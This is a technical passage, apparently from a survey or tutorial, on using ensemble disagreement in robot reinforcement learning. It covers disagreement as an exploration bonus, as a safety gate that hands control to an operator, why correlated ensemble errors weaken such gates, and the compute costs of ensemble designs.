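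Sekar and colleagues ran Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks. After 1,000 episodes of exploration and then 100 to 150 episodes with the task reward, it did about as well as Dreamer, a similar agent that had the reward from the start. In another test, Dreamer trained only on making a simulated cheetah run forwards. The data it collected were little use for learning to run backwards or flip, while Plan2Explore's data were useful for all of these tasks. A version of Plan2Explore that looked only one step ahead explored less well than the full planner. All of these tests were in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

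### A bonus for acting and a discount for learning

*SUNRISE* (Lee, Laskin and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement among Q-functions to choose actions during training. It trains five agents, each with its own policy and critic. Each policy proposes an action, and the robot takes the one for which the critics' mean value plus a multiple of their spread is highest.

The same kind of spread also reduces how much the critics learn from doubtful targets. A training example gets the weight

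$$\text{sigmoid}(-T \cdot \text{spread}) + 0.5,$$

where $T$ is a constant and the spread is that of the critics' estimates for the next state. With no spread the weight is 1. With $T = 10$ and a spread of 0.2, it is about 0.62, and it never falls below 0.5. So the agent goes to uncertain places but relies less on uncertain estimates when it updates its critics. For evaluation, SUNRISE drops the bonus and averages the five policies' actions.

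After 200,000 steps, SUNRISE raised the return of SAC, the algorithm it builds on, from 1,781 to 2,643 on Hopper and from 980 to 1,502 on Ant. The gain on a simulated cheetah was negligible. These results reflect the bonus, the weighting and the larger ensemble together, so the bonus's own contribution is unclear. The clearest evidence for the bonus is that SUNRISE learned much faster with it than without it on a pole swing-up task with sparse rewards. When Lee and colleagues added heavy noise to the rewards, the weighting alone beat the other methods they tried.

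### Both signs in one offline algorithm

A robot learning offline needs caution because it cannot check its guesses. But if a policy trained under an uncertainty penalty also generates its own imagined data, it seldom visits uncertain states, even those that would be worth the penalty. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ORPO, which uses one policy to generate the data and another to learn under the penalty.

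1. An ensemble of dynamics models trains on the fixed dataset.
2. A rollout policy trains in the learned model with a bonus for uncertainty, and the program stores the states and actions it tries.
3. The program replaces the reward on each stored step with the task reward minus a penalty for uncertainty.
4. An output policy trains on these relabelled steps, on the original dataset and on its own penalised rollouts. Only this policy goes on the robot.

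In the example, the rollout policy would choose B, and relabelling would then lower B's score from 1.7 to −0.1, so the output policy would still prefer A. But the rollout policy might also find an option C, with a reward of 2.0 and a disagreement of 0.9, that a cautious rollout policy might never have tried. After relabelling, C would score 1.1, so the output policy would prefer it to A, which scores 0.8.

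On 12 standard datasets, ORPO raised the total score from 610.0 for MOPO to 809.9 and did better on all but Hopper with random data, where the score fell from 31.7 to 9.2. Zhai and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar actions often end a Hopper episode, which makes most of the optimistic rollouts useless. They also tried making both policies optimistic. On one cheetah dataset, the resulting policy earned a higher return than MOPO's in the learned model but about the same return in the real simulator, because the model was less accurate in the states that policy reached.

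Their test of different bonus weights suggests that using a bonus rather than a slight penalty matters less than the method's name implies. On one Walker2d dataset, a weight of 0.01 scored 91.8 and a weight of −0.01, a slight penalty, scored 91.3. The output policy's penalty weight there was 2.48, so much of the benefit seems to come from relaxing the penalty while generating data. Too much optimism sharply lowered the score, to 8.6 at a weight of 1 and 0.1 at a weight of 10.

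### Choosing the sign

A bonus for disagreement is not always appropriate during training. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) penalises epistemic uncertainty during online learning to keep the agent safe throughout. The choice between a bonus and a penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the data from a visit will change later behaviour.

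| Situation | Can the robot recover from a mistake? | Does a policy learn from the visit? | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined rollouts that generate data | Yes, nothing real happens | Yes | Bonus, or a weaker penalty |
| Practice in a simulator or with soft objects | Yes | Yes | Bonus |
| Practice on a real robot near hazards | Not always | Yes | Bonus, but only where a separate safety check passes |
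| Finished policy working alone | Not always | No | Penalty, or a gate with a fallback controller |
| Finished policy with an operator who can take over | Often, if the operator is in time | Yes, if someone retrains it | Gate that hands off to the operator |

If a policy has finished training, can always recover from mistakes, and has unbiased estimates, the best weight on disagreement is zero, because caution would only reduce its reward. In practice, a penalty on disagreement helps to offset the policy's tendency to choose actions it overrates.

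### Letting a person take the risk

A handoff to a human can serve both purposes. When the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, the gate gives control to the operator, and the robot records the operator's actions. After the ensemble members train on the recording, they agree more in that state, and the gate hands off control less often. ThriftyDAgger learns from its handoffs in this way. States that are unfamiliar to the robot are often routine for the operator, so having the operator act there is less risky than letting the robot experiment.

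A fallback controller that only brakes keeps the robot safe, but the robot records nothing from beyond the edge of what it has seen. The models' disagreement there stays high, so the robot will stop at the same place next time.

The recordings also omit what would have happened if the robot had gone ahead, since they contain only the operator's action and its result. A policy can learn a good action from them, but a critic learns little about which of the robot's own actions would have failed.

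### When the bonus and the gate collide

If one score includes both a bonus and a penalty for the same disagreement, the two weights add, so the score doesn't combine curiosity with caution. With weights of +1 and −1, the disagreement cancels out and the robot chooses an action on reward alone.

A worse mistake is to train a policy with a bonus for disagreement and then deploy it behind a gate that stops it when disagreement is high. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions in each state, and each action's disagreement independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the gate's threshold. A policy that ignores disagreement triggers a handoff on 1% of steps. A policy that always picks the action with the most disagreement triggers one whenever any of the ten exceeds the threshold, which is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6% of steps. An operator who had agreed to handle 1% of steps would get almost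 ten times as many handoffs. If the policy keeps learning and loses reward at each handoff, it may instead learn to pick actions with disagreement just below the threshold, where a small error in the threshold matters most.

Gates can also ruin exploration. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) points out that filters that correct an unsafe policy's actions can make its exploration arbitrarily bad. If the gate keeps turning the robot away from states with a high exploration bonus, the robot gets no data there, so the bonus stays high and the robot keeps trying to return.

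Successful exploration creates the opposite problem. A gate based on disagreement works partly because experts avoid danger, and an exploring agent does not. If the agent drove off a ledge fifty times in training, its dynamics models may all predict the fall accurately, and their agreement would let the robot drive off again. Exploration data therefore make a gate based only on disagreement less safe near hazards, even though they improve the models.

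### Keeping the two uses apart

The simplest remedy is to keep the bonus out of anything the deployed robot uses. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent adds the bonus only when it picks a training action, and its main Q-function learns without it. Removing the bonus from action selection then gives a policy that no longer favors uncertainty. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate exploration policy only to choose training actions. By contrast, *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) uses an optimistic Q-function, which adds the critics' disagreement to the ordinary value. This estimate is most inflated in unfamiliar states, so a gate should not use it to test for low value.

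Where the robot must explore near hazards, the builder can reward disagreement in the objective and penalise it in a safety constraint. ActSafe maximises disagreement among policies whose total safety cost stays within a limit under the worst plausible model. After a set number of episodes, it switches to the task reward. In a pendulum test with a statistical model in place of an ensemble, it broke no safety limits while learning. The same method without the worst-case check did break them, but reached a higher final reward. On tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble, and they first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without counting violations. Few real robots could be allowed to do that outside a controlled setting.

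*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also includes the handoff in training. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that serves as the fallback controller. SOOPER adds the ensemble's standard deviation to the reward when the new policy trains in imagined rollouts, and to the estimated safety cost that the gate checks on the real robot. The gate adds the safety cost so far to the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback policy takes over.

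Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 3, the predicted further cost is 4 and the penalty for uncertainty is 5. The total is 12, which is over budget, so the robot hands off. If more data lowers the penalty to 1, the total falls to 8 and the new policy keeps control. SOOPER records data whichever policy is acting.

The imagined rollouts end wherever the gate would hand control to the fallback policy. The final reward is a cautious estimate of the return the fallback policy would get from there, so the new policy learns the value of a handoff. If this reward were too high, the new policy would learn to trigger handoffs, and if it were too low, it would avoid them even where the fallback does well. Earlier methods left the designer to choose this reward.

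Wendl and colleagues tried SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal. Across five repeated training runs, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout and by the end earned about twice the reward of its cautious starting policy. Their guarantee assumes that the fallback policy is safe from the start and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. It limits the expected total cost of an episode, so it does not rule out individual collisions.

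A builder who leaves the gate out of training can still explore first, retrain the policy on the task reward alone, and then set the gate's threshold from runs of that final policy. The gate should also check predicted cost or value, so that it can stop the robot at hazards that exploration has made familiar.

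## Why members of an ensemble make the same mistakes

A gate based on disagreement can catch a mistake only if the ensemble members make different mistakes. If every member steers 10° too far left, their proposals match and the robot keeps control. How often this happens depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

### What correlation does to the gate

Let $e_m$ be the difference between member $m$'s output and the correct one on inputs of one kind, such as camera images recorded at dusk. Suppose that across many such inputs these errors average zero, each member's errors have variance $s^2$, and any two members' errors have correlation $r$. The errors don't tend to rise and fall together when $r = 0$, and they are identical when $r = 1$.

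When two members' outputs are compared, the correct output cancels out, leaving the difference between their errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(e_i - e_j)^2\right] = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r).$$

The sample variance across members, which divides by $M-1$, is half the average squared difference between pairs, so the expected disagreement is $s^2(1-r)$. The formula given earlier divides by $M$, so its result is 20% smaller for five members.

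The error of the ensemble's average is the average of the errors. Squaring it produces $M$ terms that each average $s^2$ and $M(M-1)$ terms that each average $rs^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m\Big)^2\right] = \frac{Ms^2 + M(M-1)rs^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

The table gives both quantities for five members, as multiples of $s^2$.

| Correlation $r$ | Expected disagreement | Squared error of the average |
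|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The members are equally accurate in every row, yet the gate triggers least often when the ensemble's error is largest. Adding members barely helps. At a correlation of 0.9, an ensemble of fifty still has a squared error of 0.902, and the expected disagreement does not depend on $M$.

If the correlation were the same everywhere, disagreement would still rise with error, and a threshold could separate good states from bad ones. The gate can fail when the correlation is higher in the unfamiliar states it is meant to catch. Suppose $s^2 = 1$ and $r = 0.2$ in a familiar state, while $s^2 = 4$ and $r = 0.9$ in an unfamiliar one. The squared error of the average rises from 0.36 to 3.68, but the expected disagreement falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

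On any single input, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus the variance between them (dividing by $M$, the number of members). Disagreement therefore measures how much better the average is than a typical member, but it doesn't measure any error they all share. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity for classifiers.

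### The same gaps and biases in the data

Training pushes every member towards the recorded answers, including the wrong ones. If a badly calibrated camera shifted every demonstrated grasp by 2 cm, every member would learn the shift, which would add 4 cm² to the squared error without adding to their disagreement.

Networks trained on the same data also tend to find the same inputs difficult. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared pairs of image classifiers by the share of images they labelled differently. If two networks each chose among ten labels, were right on 90% of images and made unrelated errors, they would differ on about 19% of images. Networks trained from different random starting weights differed less than they would if their errors were unrelated. One likely reason is that some images resemble the training examples less than others, so both networks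 get them wrong.

### The same architecture

Fort and colleagues also give the best evidence that random starting weights matter. Networks they trained from different starting weights ended up with almost unrelated weights and made clearly different predictions. The alternatives they tried, such as dropout or random changes to one trained network's weights, produced functions that stayed close to the original. When they showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on everyday objects, the divergence between predictions averaged 0.384 for independently trained networks, against 0.034 to 0.155 for the alternatives. They also varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately, and found that both added variety but the starting weights added more.

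Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analyse critics as if they were infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the architecture alone determines how much a training example at one input moves the prediction at another. Members with the same architecture therefore generalise from the data in the same way, and differ only because of their starting weights. Real networks are not infinitely wide, so the result helps explain why members make the same mistakes but does not measure how large the effect is.

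More accurate members may also make more similar predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found that the most accurate image classifiers made very similar predictions, while older, less accurate ones made quite different predictions.

### A shared pretrained backbone

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. Training several from scratch costs too much for most builders. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead take one pretrained policy and continue its training several times on the same robot data, shuffled differently each time. Because every member starts from the same weights, the ensemble loses the variety that different starting weights would provide, which is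 the larger of the two sources that Fort and colleagues measured.

These policies turn random noise into an action over several steps, like the diffusion policies described earlier. Römer and colleagues measure how much the policies differ in the direction they move the same noisy action at each step, and call this velocity-field disagreement. On a real robot, with unfamiliar objects added to the scene, an ensemble of two detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.73, and an ensemble of four with 0.78. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing scores 0.5.

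They also replaced the second member with a copy of the first that had random noise added to its weights. With the settings that used the least compute, the copy scored 0.68 and a separately trained second member scored 0.70. One policy with added noise may therefore provide much of the benefit of two members with a common ancestor.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) repeated part of this work on ten simulated household tasks. Velocity-field disagreement between two policies ranked the tasks by success rate with a correlation of 0.75, while the number of demonstrations available for each task gave 0.82. Within a task, disagreement barely predicted failure. The probability that a failed start had higher disagreement than a successful one was 0.55, where chance is 0.5.

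A gate would give this result if both policies failed from the same starting positions, but luck explains some of it. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs from the same start, which no score could have predicted. Keller and colleagues also scored only the first observation. Römer and colleagues scored the whole run, which lets a gate detect problems that develop later.

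### Shared targets in Q-ensembles

Critics' mistakes are also correlated because each critic learns from estimates of later values. Most ensemble methods, including An and colleagues' SAC-N, combine all the critics' estimates for the next state into one cautious target and train every critic towards it.

Suppose a recorded action leads from state A to state B with no reward, and five critics value B at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their spread, or standard deviation, is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, critics that each use their own estimate get targets for A of 1.8, 3.6, 4.5, 5.4 and 7.2, so their disagreement about B carries back to A. If they share the mean minus the spread, the target is 2.7 for all five. Once they have learned it, they agree about A, and a gate based on their spread doesn't trigger there, one step before B. A gate based on low value could still trigger, because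 the estimate for A is reduced.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a related result in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If a program represents a value as a bell curve and fits it by squared error to an uncertain target, treating the two as independent, the fitted curve has no spread, no matter how uncertain the target is.

Ghasemipour and colleagues show that a shared cautious target can even raise a value. Write $\delta$ for the part of a critic's estimate that comes from its random starting weights, and $B$ for the matrix that carries estimates back from later states to earlier ones. In their infinite-width analysis, the amount subtracted for uncertainty is

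$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(B\delta)^2\right]} \;\text{ with independent targets, and }\; B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^2\right]} \;\text{ with shared ones.}$$

The left-hand expression is a square root, so it is never negative. The right-hand expression can be negative because raising a network's estimate in one place can lower it elsewhere, which gives $B$ negative entries. Suppose the entries of $B$ for one action are 1 and −0.8, and the spreads they multiply are 1 and 2. With shared targets, the penalty is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, which is a bonus. With independent targets, and if the two parts of $\delta$ are unrelated, the penalty is $\sqrt{1 + 2.56}$, or about 1.9. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a toy problem 1,000 times with simple linear critics, and shared targets produced a bonus somewhere in 221 of those runs.

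The next experiment compared the approaches on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross after learning from recordings of other routes. With shared targets, the robot failed completely. With 64 independent critics, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on two versions of the largest maze, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the previous best method. The settings were chosen separately for each task, which favors the new method, but the programs with shared and independent targets differed by only two lines of code. The pattern was weaker on easier walking and running tasks. Four critics that used their minimum as a shared target did as well as independent ones, though with 64 critics the shared version got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets.

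Critics that share most of their layers were competitive with separate networks on the easier tasks, but with most settings they failed on the mazes.

### Extrapolating alike

Ensemble members may all extend the same pattern to situations where they have no data, but a disagreement gate relies on their predictions diverging there. Suppose five dynamics models learn from recordings of an arm moving through open air, where a command to descend 1 cm always lowers the gripper by 1 cm. No recording includes a table. When the gripper reaches one, every model can still predict a descent of 1 cm, even though the gripper cannot descend at all. Lu and colleagues' tests of dynamics models are consistent with this, since disagreement tracked model error better than it tracked distance from the data.

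Osband and colleagues point out that if an agent has never received a reward, every training target for its critics is zero. The critics may then all learn to predict zero in every state, including states the agent has never visited, because nothing in the data makes them differ there.

### Is an ensemble better than one larger model?

Abe and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement adds information that a single network lacks. They built ensembles of five image classifiers from 13 architectures and compared familiar images with shifted ones, such as pictures from a different source. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as a gate requires. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images, differing by a few percentage points at most. Exact Bayesian inference, which ensembles are often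 said to approximate, does give more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment for individual uncertainty.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four medium-sized networks with one larger network of the same overall accuracy. The ensemble and the larger network improved predictions on mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. They conclude that disagreement estimates how much a larger model would help, and that a suitable single model can provide the same benefits as an ensemble.

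This matters less for robots. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, which indicates how uncertain it is. A cloned policy trained on squared error outputs only an action, so a single network gives no measure of uncertainty. For such policies, disagreement between ensemble members may be the easiest signal of uncertainty to obtain, even if it isn't the only one.

Abe and colleagues still call ensembles a reliable way to improve a network's performance, and they note that training a single model to match one isn't always straightforward. In Römer and colleagues' tests, in simulation and on a real robot, a two-member ensemble detected failures with a balanced accuracy 8 percentage points above the best of four other detectors. Ensembles also have an advantage over dropout. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole training set leaves the spread from dropout unchanged,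 so the spread does not shrink as evidence accumulates.

The main alternative to ensembles of large robot policies is now a single policy with a separate measure of how unfamiliar a scene is. Keller and colleagues compare the policy's internal representation of a scene with those of its training scenes, and compute a score that approaches 1 when the scene is far from all of them. Across tasks, their best version correlated with success at 0.77, about the same as the two-policy ensemble. Within tasks, it was also close to chance at ranking failures. The score can mispredict failure because a policy can fail in a familiar scene and succeed in an unfamiliar one.

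### Remedies and what they cost

#### Different data for each member

Bootstrapping leaves out more than a third of the distinct examples from each member's sample, yet any two members' samples still share about 40% of the original examples. Resampling also cannot add data that the original dataset lacks. If no recording includes a table, no sample will include one, and if every recorded reward is zero, every sample will contain only zeros.

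A builder with recordings from several operators, cameras or rooms could instead train each member on a different mix of sources. A bias in one source would then show up as disagreement between members, though with only a few dozen demonstrations, each member might perform too poorly to use.

#### Randomised prior functions

Osband and colleagues add disagreement that does not come from the data. In their method, each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of a trainable network and a prior function, a second network with fixed random weights. Hoel and colleagues used this method for their simulated truck.

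For the critics that have seen only zero rewards, the priors might output 3, −2, 1, −1 and 4 in a visited state. The trainable networks then learn −3, 2, −1, 1 and −4, so every sum is zero. In an unvisited state, the priors might output 2, −3, 4, 0 and −1. The trainable networks have no data there and might output −1, 1, −1, 0 and 1. The sums are 1, −2, 3, 0 and 0, so the critics disagree.

Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior for linear models with normally distributed noise, but neural networks have no such guarantee. How much the members disagree far from the data depends on the scale of the priors, which the builder chooses. A trainable network may also learn to cancel its prior beyond the data as well as on it. Priors don't correct for biased data either, because the members still agree on the recorded answer wherever there is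 one. Osband and colleagues designed the method for exploration, and a builder who uses it in a gate has to set the scale by testing on unfamiliar inputs.

#### Different architectures or sensors

Abe and colleagues' 2023 study formed over 1,000 ensembles of four from a pool of trained image classifiers. When the members' average accuracy was the same, mixed architectures generally did slightly better than four networks of the same architecture. But the best ensembles overall combined the most accurate networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions. In the 2022 study, ensembles with mixed architectures were no more robust to shifted images than expected from their accuracy on familiar images.

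Both results concern the accuracy of the ensemble's average. A gate depends on members disagreeing when that average is wrong, so a slightly less accurate ensemble could be worth using if its members did this. Neither study measured such disagreement for robots.

Giving members different sensors separates their errors more directly. If one member uses only the overhead camera and another only the wrist camera, glare on one lens cannot mislead both. Keller and colleagues' measures of unfamiliarity for individual inputs show the same separation. When they reworded the instruction, the measure based only on the instruction distinguished reworded starts from normal ones perfectly, while those based only on a camera or the arm's position stayed at chance. But a member with one sensor lacks information. If the arm blocks the overhead camera, the member using it may guess, and the gate will hand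 off control even though the other member has a clear view.

#### Penalties for agreement

A builder can also add a term to the training objective that rewards members for differing. In 2023, Abe and colleagues tried four such terms on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Encouraging differences improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, the terms made 61% worse and left 29% about the same. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

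Abe and colleagues attribute the harm from forcing classifiers to differ to predictions that were already right. If two classifiers both give the correct label a probability of 0.98, they can differ by much only if at least one becomes less confident, which lowers the average. Models that output numbers can differ without making the average worse. If the correct answer is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 still average 10. Abe and colleagues confirmed that large ensembles that predict numbers can benefit from being forced to differ. Most policies and dynamics models in robotics output numbers, so the warning about classifiers doesn't apply to them directly.

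Forcing members to differ can also make a gate hand off control unnecessarily. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly labelled most of the images on which the extra term created the most disagreement. This problem is hard to avoid because of the identity between error and disagreement. If the members' average squared error at a state is 0.01, the variance between them cannot exceed 0.01, so a term that forces the variance higher than that must make the members less accurate. An and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by making critics differ in their gradients rather than in their values at recorded actions.

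#### Independent targets

For critics, the simplest remedy is to let each one learn from its own estimates, and to apply caution only when the program chooses or checks actions. This needs no extra networks. However, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their ensembles needed an additional penalty on unrecorded actions when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour, such as recordings of an expert alone. They argue that critics cannot predict what poor actions lead to without examples of them. Robot demonstrations often have this narrow range. Large ensembles are also slow to train. In one comparison, 64 separate critics trained at about a ninth of the speed of one.

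### Checks a builder can run

The correlation between members' errors is easy to estimate from held-out data. Record the members' average squared error, $S$, and their average disagreement, $D$, calculated by dividing by $M-1$. Then

$$r = 1 - \frac{D}{S}.$$

The held-out data should include conditions that the training data lack, such as a new room, object or operator. Randomly chosen rows from the training recordings are too similar to the rest to reveal much. Suppose five dynamics models have $S = 1.0$ cm² and $D = 0.7$ cm² in the usual room, giving a correlation of 0.3. In a new room, $S = 6.0$ cm² and $D = 0.9$ cm², giving a correlation of 0.85. The squared error of the average rises twelvefold, from 0.44 to 5.28 cm², while disagreement rises by less than a third. A disagreement threshold that tolerates ordinary variation in the usual room would miss most of the change.

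The calculation needs a correct answer for each input. For a dynamics model, this is the next state in the recording. For a policy it is an expert's label, and for a critic it is the return that followed. Noise in these answers adds the same amount to every member's error, which inflates the estimated correlation. For a policy, the builder can estimate the noise by asking the expert to label some states twice and taking half the average squared difference between the two labels. Subtracting this estimate from $S$ corrects the formula. If the noise is 1.0 in the new room, the correlation drops from 0.85 to 0.82.

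The builder should also collect inputs on which the ensemble's average is known to be wrong by more than the task allows, and count how many have disagreement below the gate's threshold. If 18 of 60 do, the gate would miss 30% of those errors, however well it performs on ordinary data. It also helps to test inputs with no right answer, such as a blank camera image or an instruction that names an absent object. Low disagreement on these is a bad sign, but high disagreement is weaker evidence that the gate works, because an obviously strange input may be easier to detect than a plausible mistake.

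When no correct answers are available, an outside model can expose errors that all the members share. The builder trains one more model with a different architecture, sensor or data source and runs it on recordings, so it never has to run on the robot. The builder then inspects the moments when the ensemble agrees but the outside model differs sharply. A person has to look at these because some will be the outside model's own mistakes.

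Someone building an ensemble on a pretrained policy can repeat Römer and colleagues' comparison with a copy made by adding noise to one member's weights. If the copy detects unfamiliar inputs as well as the second member does, the extra training run has added little variety.

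## Running several models within the control loop's time limit

Every ensemble member has to finish before the robot needs its next command. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each. Suppose one policy network takes 6 ms to run. Running five such networks one after another takes 30 ms, so the command arrives 10 ms late. If the five share their early layers, which take 5 ms, and each has its own final layers, which take 1 ms, the total is 10 ms. These illustrative figures leave out the time for reading sensors and sending the command.

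A slow gate can also cause the failures it should catch, because the extra delay can disturb a robot's motion and push it into unfamiliar states (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026, *VLA-FAIL*).

### Four separate costs

Besides increasing latency, the delay before each command, an ensemble needs more training, memory and energy than a single model. A design that reduces one of these may not reduce the others.

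Five separate networks need five training runs, which take far more compute for a large policy than for a small one. Memory use also grows with each network. $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that Seligmann and colleagues tested, has 3.6 billion weights. At two bytes each, one copy takes 7.2 GB and five take 36 GB, more than the 32 GB on the high-end graphics card they used.

Energy use depends on the total computation, whether the networks run in sequence or in parallel. If a processor draws 50 watts while computing, a 6 ms pass uses 0.3 joules. At 50 decisions a second, one network uses 15 watts on average, five separate networks use 75, and the version with shared early layers uses 25. Running the five separate networks in parallel on five processors would cut their latency to 6 ms but still use 75 watts.

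### One trunk with several heads

The shared early layers are called the trunk, and the separate final layers are heads like those of bootstrapped DQN. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) introduced a family of these branching networks and found that sharing layers could even improve an ensemble's performance.

The drawback for a gate is again that shared layers make the heads more alike. If the trunk converts a picture of a glass door into the same numbers as a picture of an open corridor, every head proposes driving on.

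How the heads train also affects how diverse their predictions are. *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration* (2023) examines classifiers whose heads train on the error of their average prediction. Each head's correction is proportional to the probability it already gives the right label. If two heads give that label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their corrections have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the better head learns faster and the predictions become less diverse.

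Policies that output numbers have a different problem. Heads that err in opposite directions can average to the right answer, so training on the average's error does not make the heads agree. The gate would then detect disagreement in a familiar state. Training each head on its own error avoids both problems.

### Random masks in one network

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network, both in training and while the robot runs. Each pass uses a different random mask, and the spread of the outputs measures disagreement. This takes less training and memory than several separate networks but no less computation while the robot runs, because ten masks require ten passes. If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers only have to run once.

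Menda and colleagues used this method in DropoutDAgger. The learner proposes an action under each dropout mask. If at least a fraction $p$ of the proposals lie within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action, the robot executes the average proposal. Otherwise, the expert acts. With ten masks and $p = 0.6$, at least six proposals must be close enough, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The first test of the rule used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and measured safety by the reward that learner and expert earned together. DropoutDAgger kept this reward as high as the expert earned alone, while the discrepancy rule and ordinary DAgger lowered it. In a second test, a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance readings. Both DropoutDAgger and the discrepancy rule kept the car safe, but DropoutDAgger produced a better learner. These results come from training, where the expert's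 action is available at every step.

The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the builder chooses. At a rate of zero, every pass gives the same output and DropoutDAgger reduces to the discrepancy rule. Menda and colleagues recommend choosing the rate by the error it gives on held-out demonstrations. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add that dropout is hard to apply to a large pretrained policy trained without it.

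### Several members inside one network

*BatchEnsemble* (2020) stores one shared weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds 2,000 numbers. Five members therefore need 1.01 million numbers instead of 5 million.

The paper says this removes both the memory and the computation bottleneck. It clearly saves memory, but five members still need about five times the arithmetic of one, because each computes its own intermediate results at every layer. A graphics card with spare capacity can process them together in little extra time, but a small onboard processor may not be able to. The members are also less free to differ, since each one's weights at a given layer are a rescaled copy of the same matrix.

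Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks run all the ensemble members in a single pass. During training, the network receives several unrelated inputs at once, such as three camera images, and learns to give the right answer for each. Each output is most accurate when it ignores the other two images, so the network divides into separate subnetworks. On the robot, all three inputs receive the same image, and the network outputs three proposals. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) reports that the subnetworks behave like independently trained networks while needing few extra parameters and little extra computing. Because the members share one network, a policy only just large enough for its task cannot hold three.

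Packed ensembles divide a network into narrower ones that run side by side and share no weights. Five layers, each with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, have 200,000 weights in total, compared with a million for one layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Widening each of the five to 400 inputs and outputs raises their total to only 800,000. Because the members also start from different random weights, this design keeps the variety that Fort and colleagues found most important. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) finds that small independent networks can work as well in an ensemble as large ones, but it leaves tasks more complex than image classification to future work.

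### Epinets

An epinet is a small network attached to a large trained one. As *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes it, the program runs the large network once, keeps the features from its last layer, and combines them with a random list of numbers $z$. The prediction is

$$f_z(x) = \mu(x) + g(\phi(x), z) + g^{P}(\phi(x), z),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the large network's output, $\phi(x)$ its features, $g$ a small trainable network and $g^{P}$ a small network with fixed random weights, which works like the prior functions described earlier. Each $z$ acts as a different member, so an extra member costs only another pass through the small networks.

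*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) reports that a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of members, with orders of magnitude less computation. A joint prediction gives the probability of several outcomes together. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that it has the same side on both faces but not which side. Both give heads a 50% chance on a single flip, but the first gives two heads in a row a 25% chance and the second gives it 50%. Only the joint prediction shows whether a person is uncertain because the flip is random or because they don't know which side the coin has.

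*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) used 1,000 values of $z$ for each prediction, and its epinets were several orders of magnitude smaller than the image classifiers they were attached to. A robot could run that many samples within its control loop's time limit, but the epinet cannot recover what the large network's features leave out, such as the glass door. A builder can reduce this risk by also feeding the raw image to the epinet's fixed random part.

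### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce an ensemble's outputs. Running the student instead of the ensemble reduces latency, memory and energy use on the robot, but the builder still has to train the whole ensemble first.

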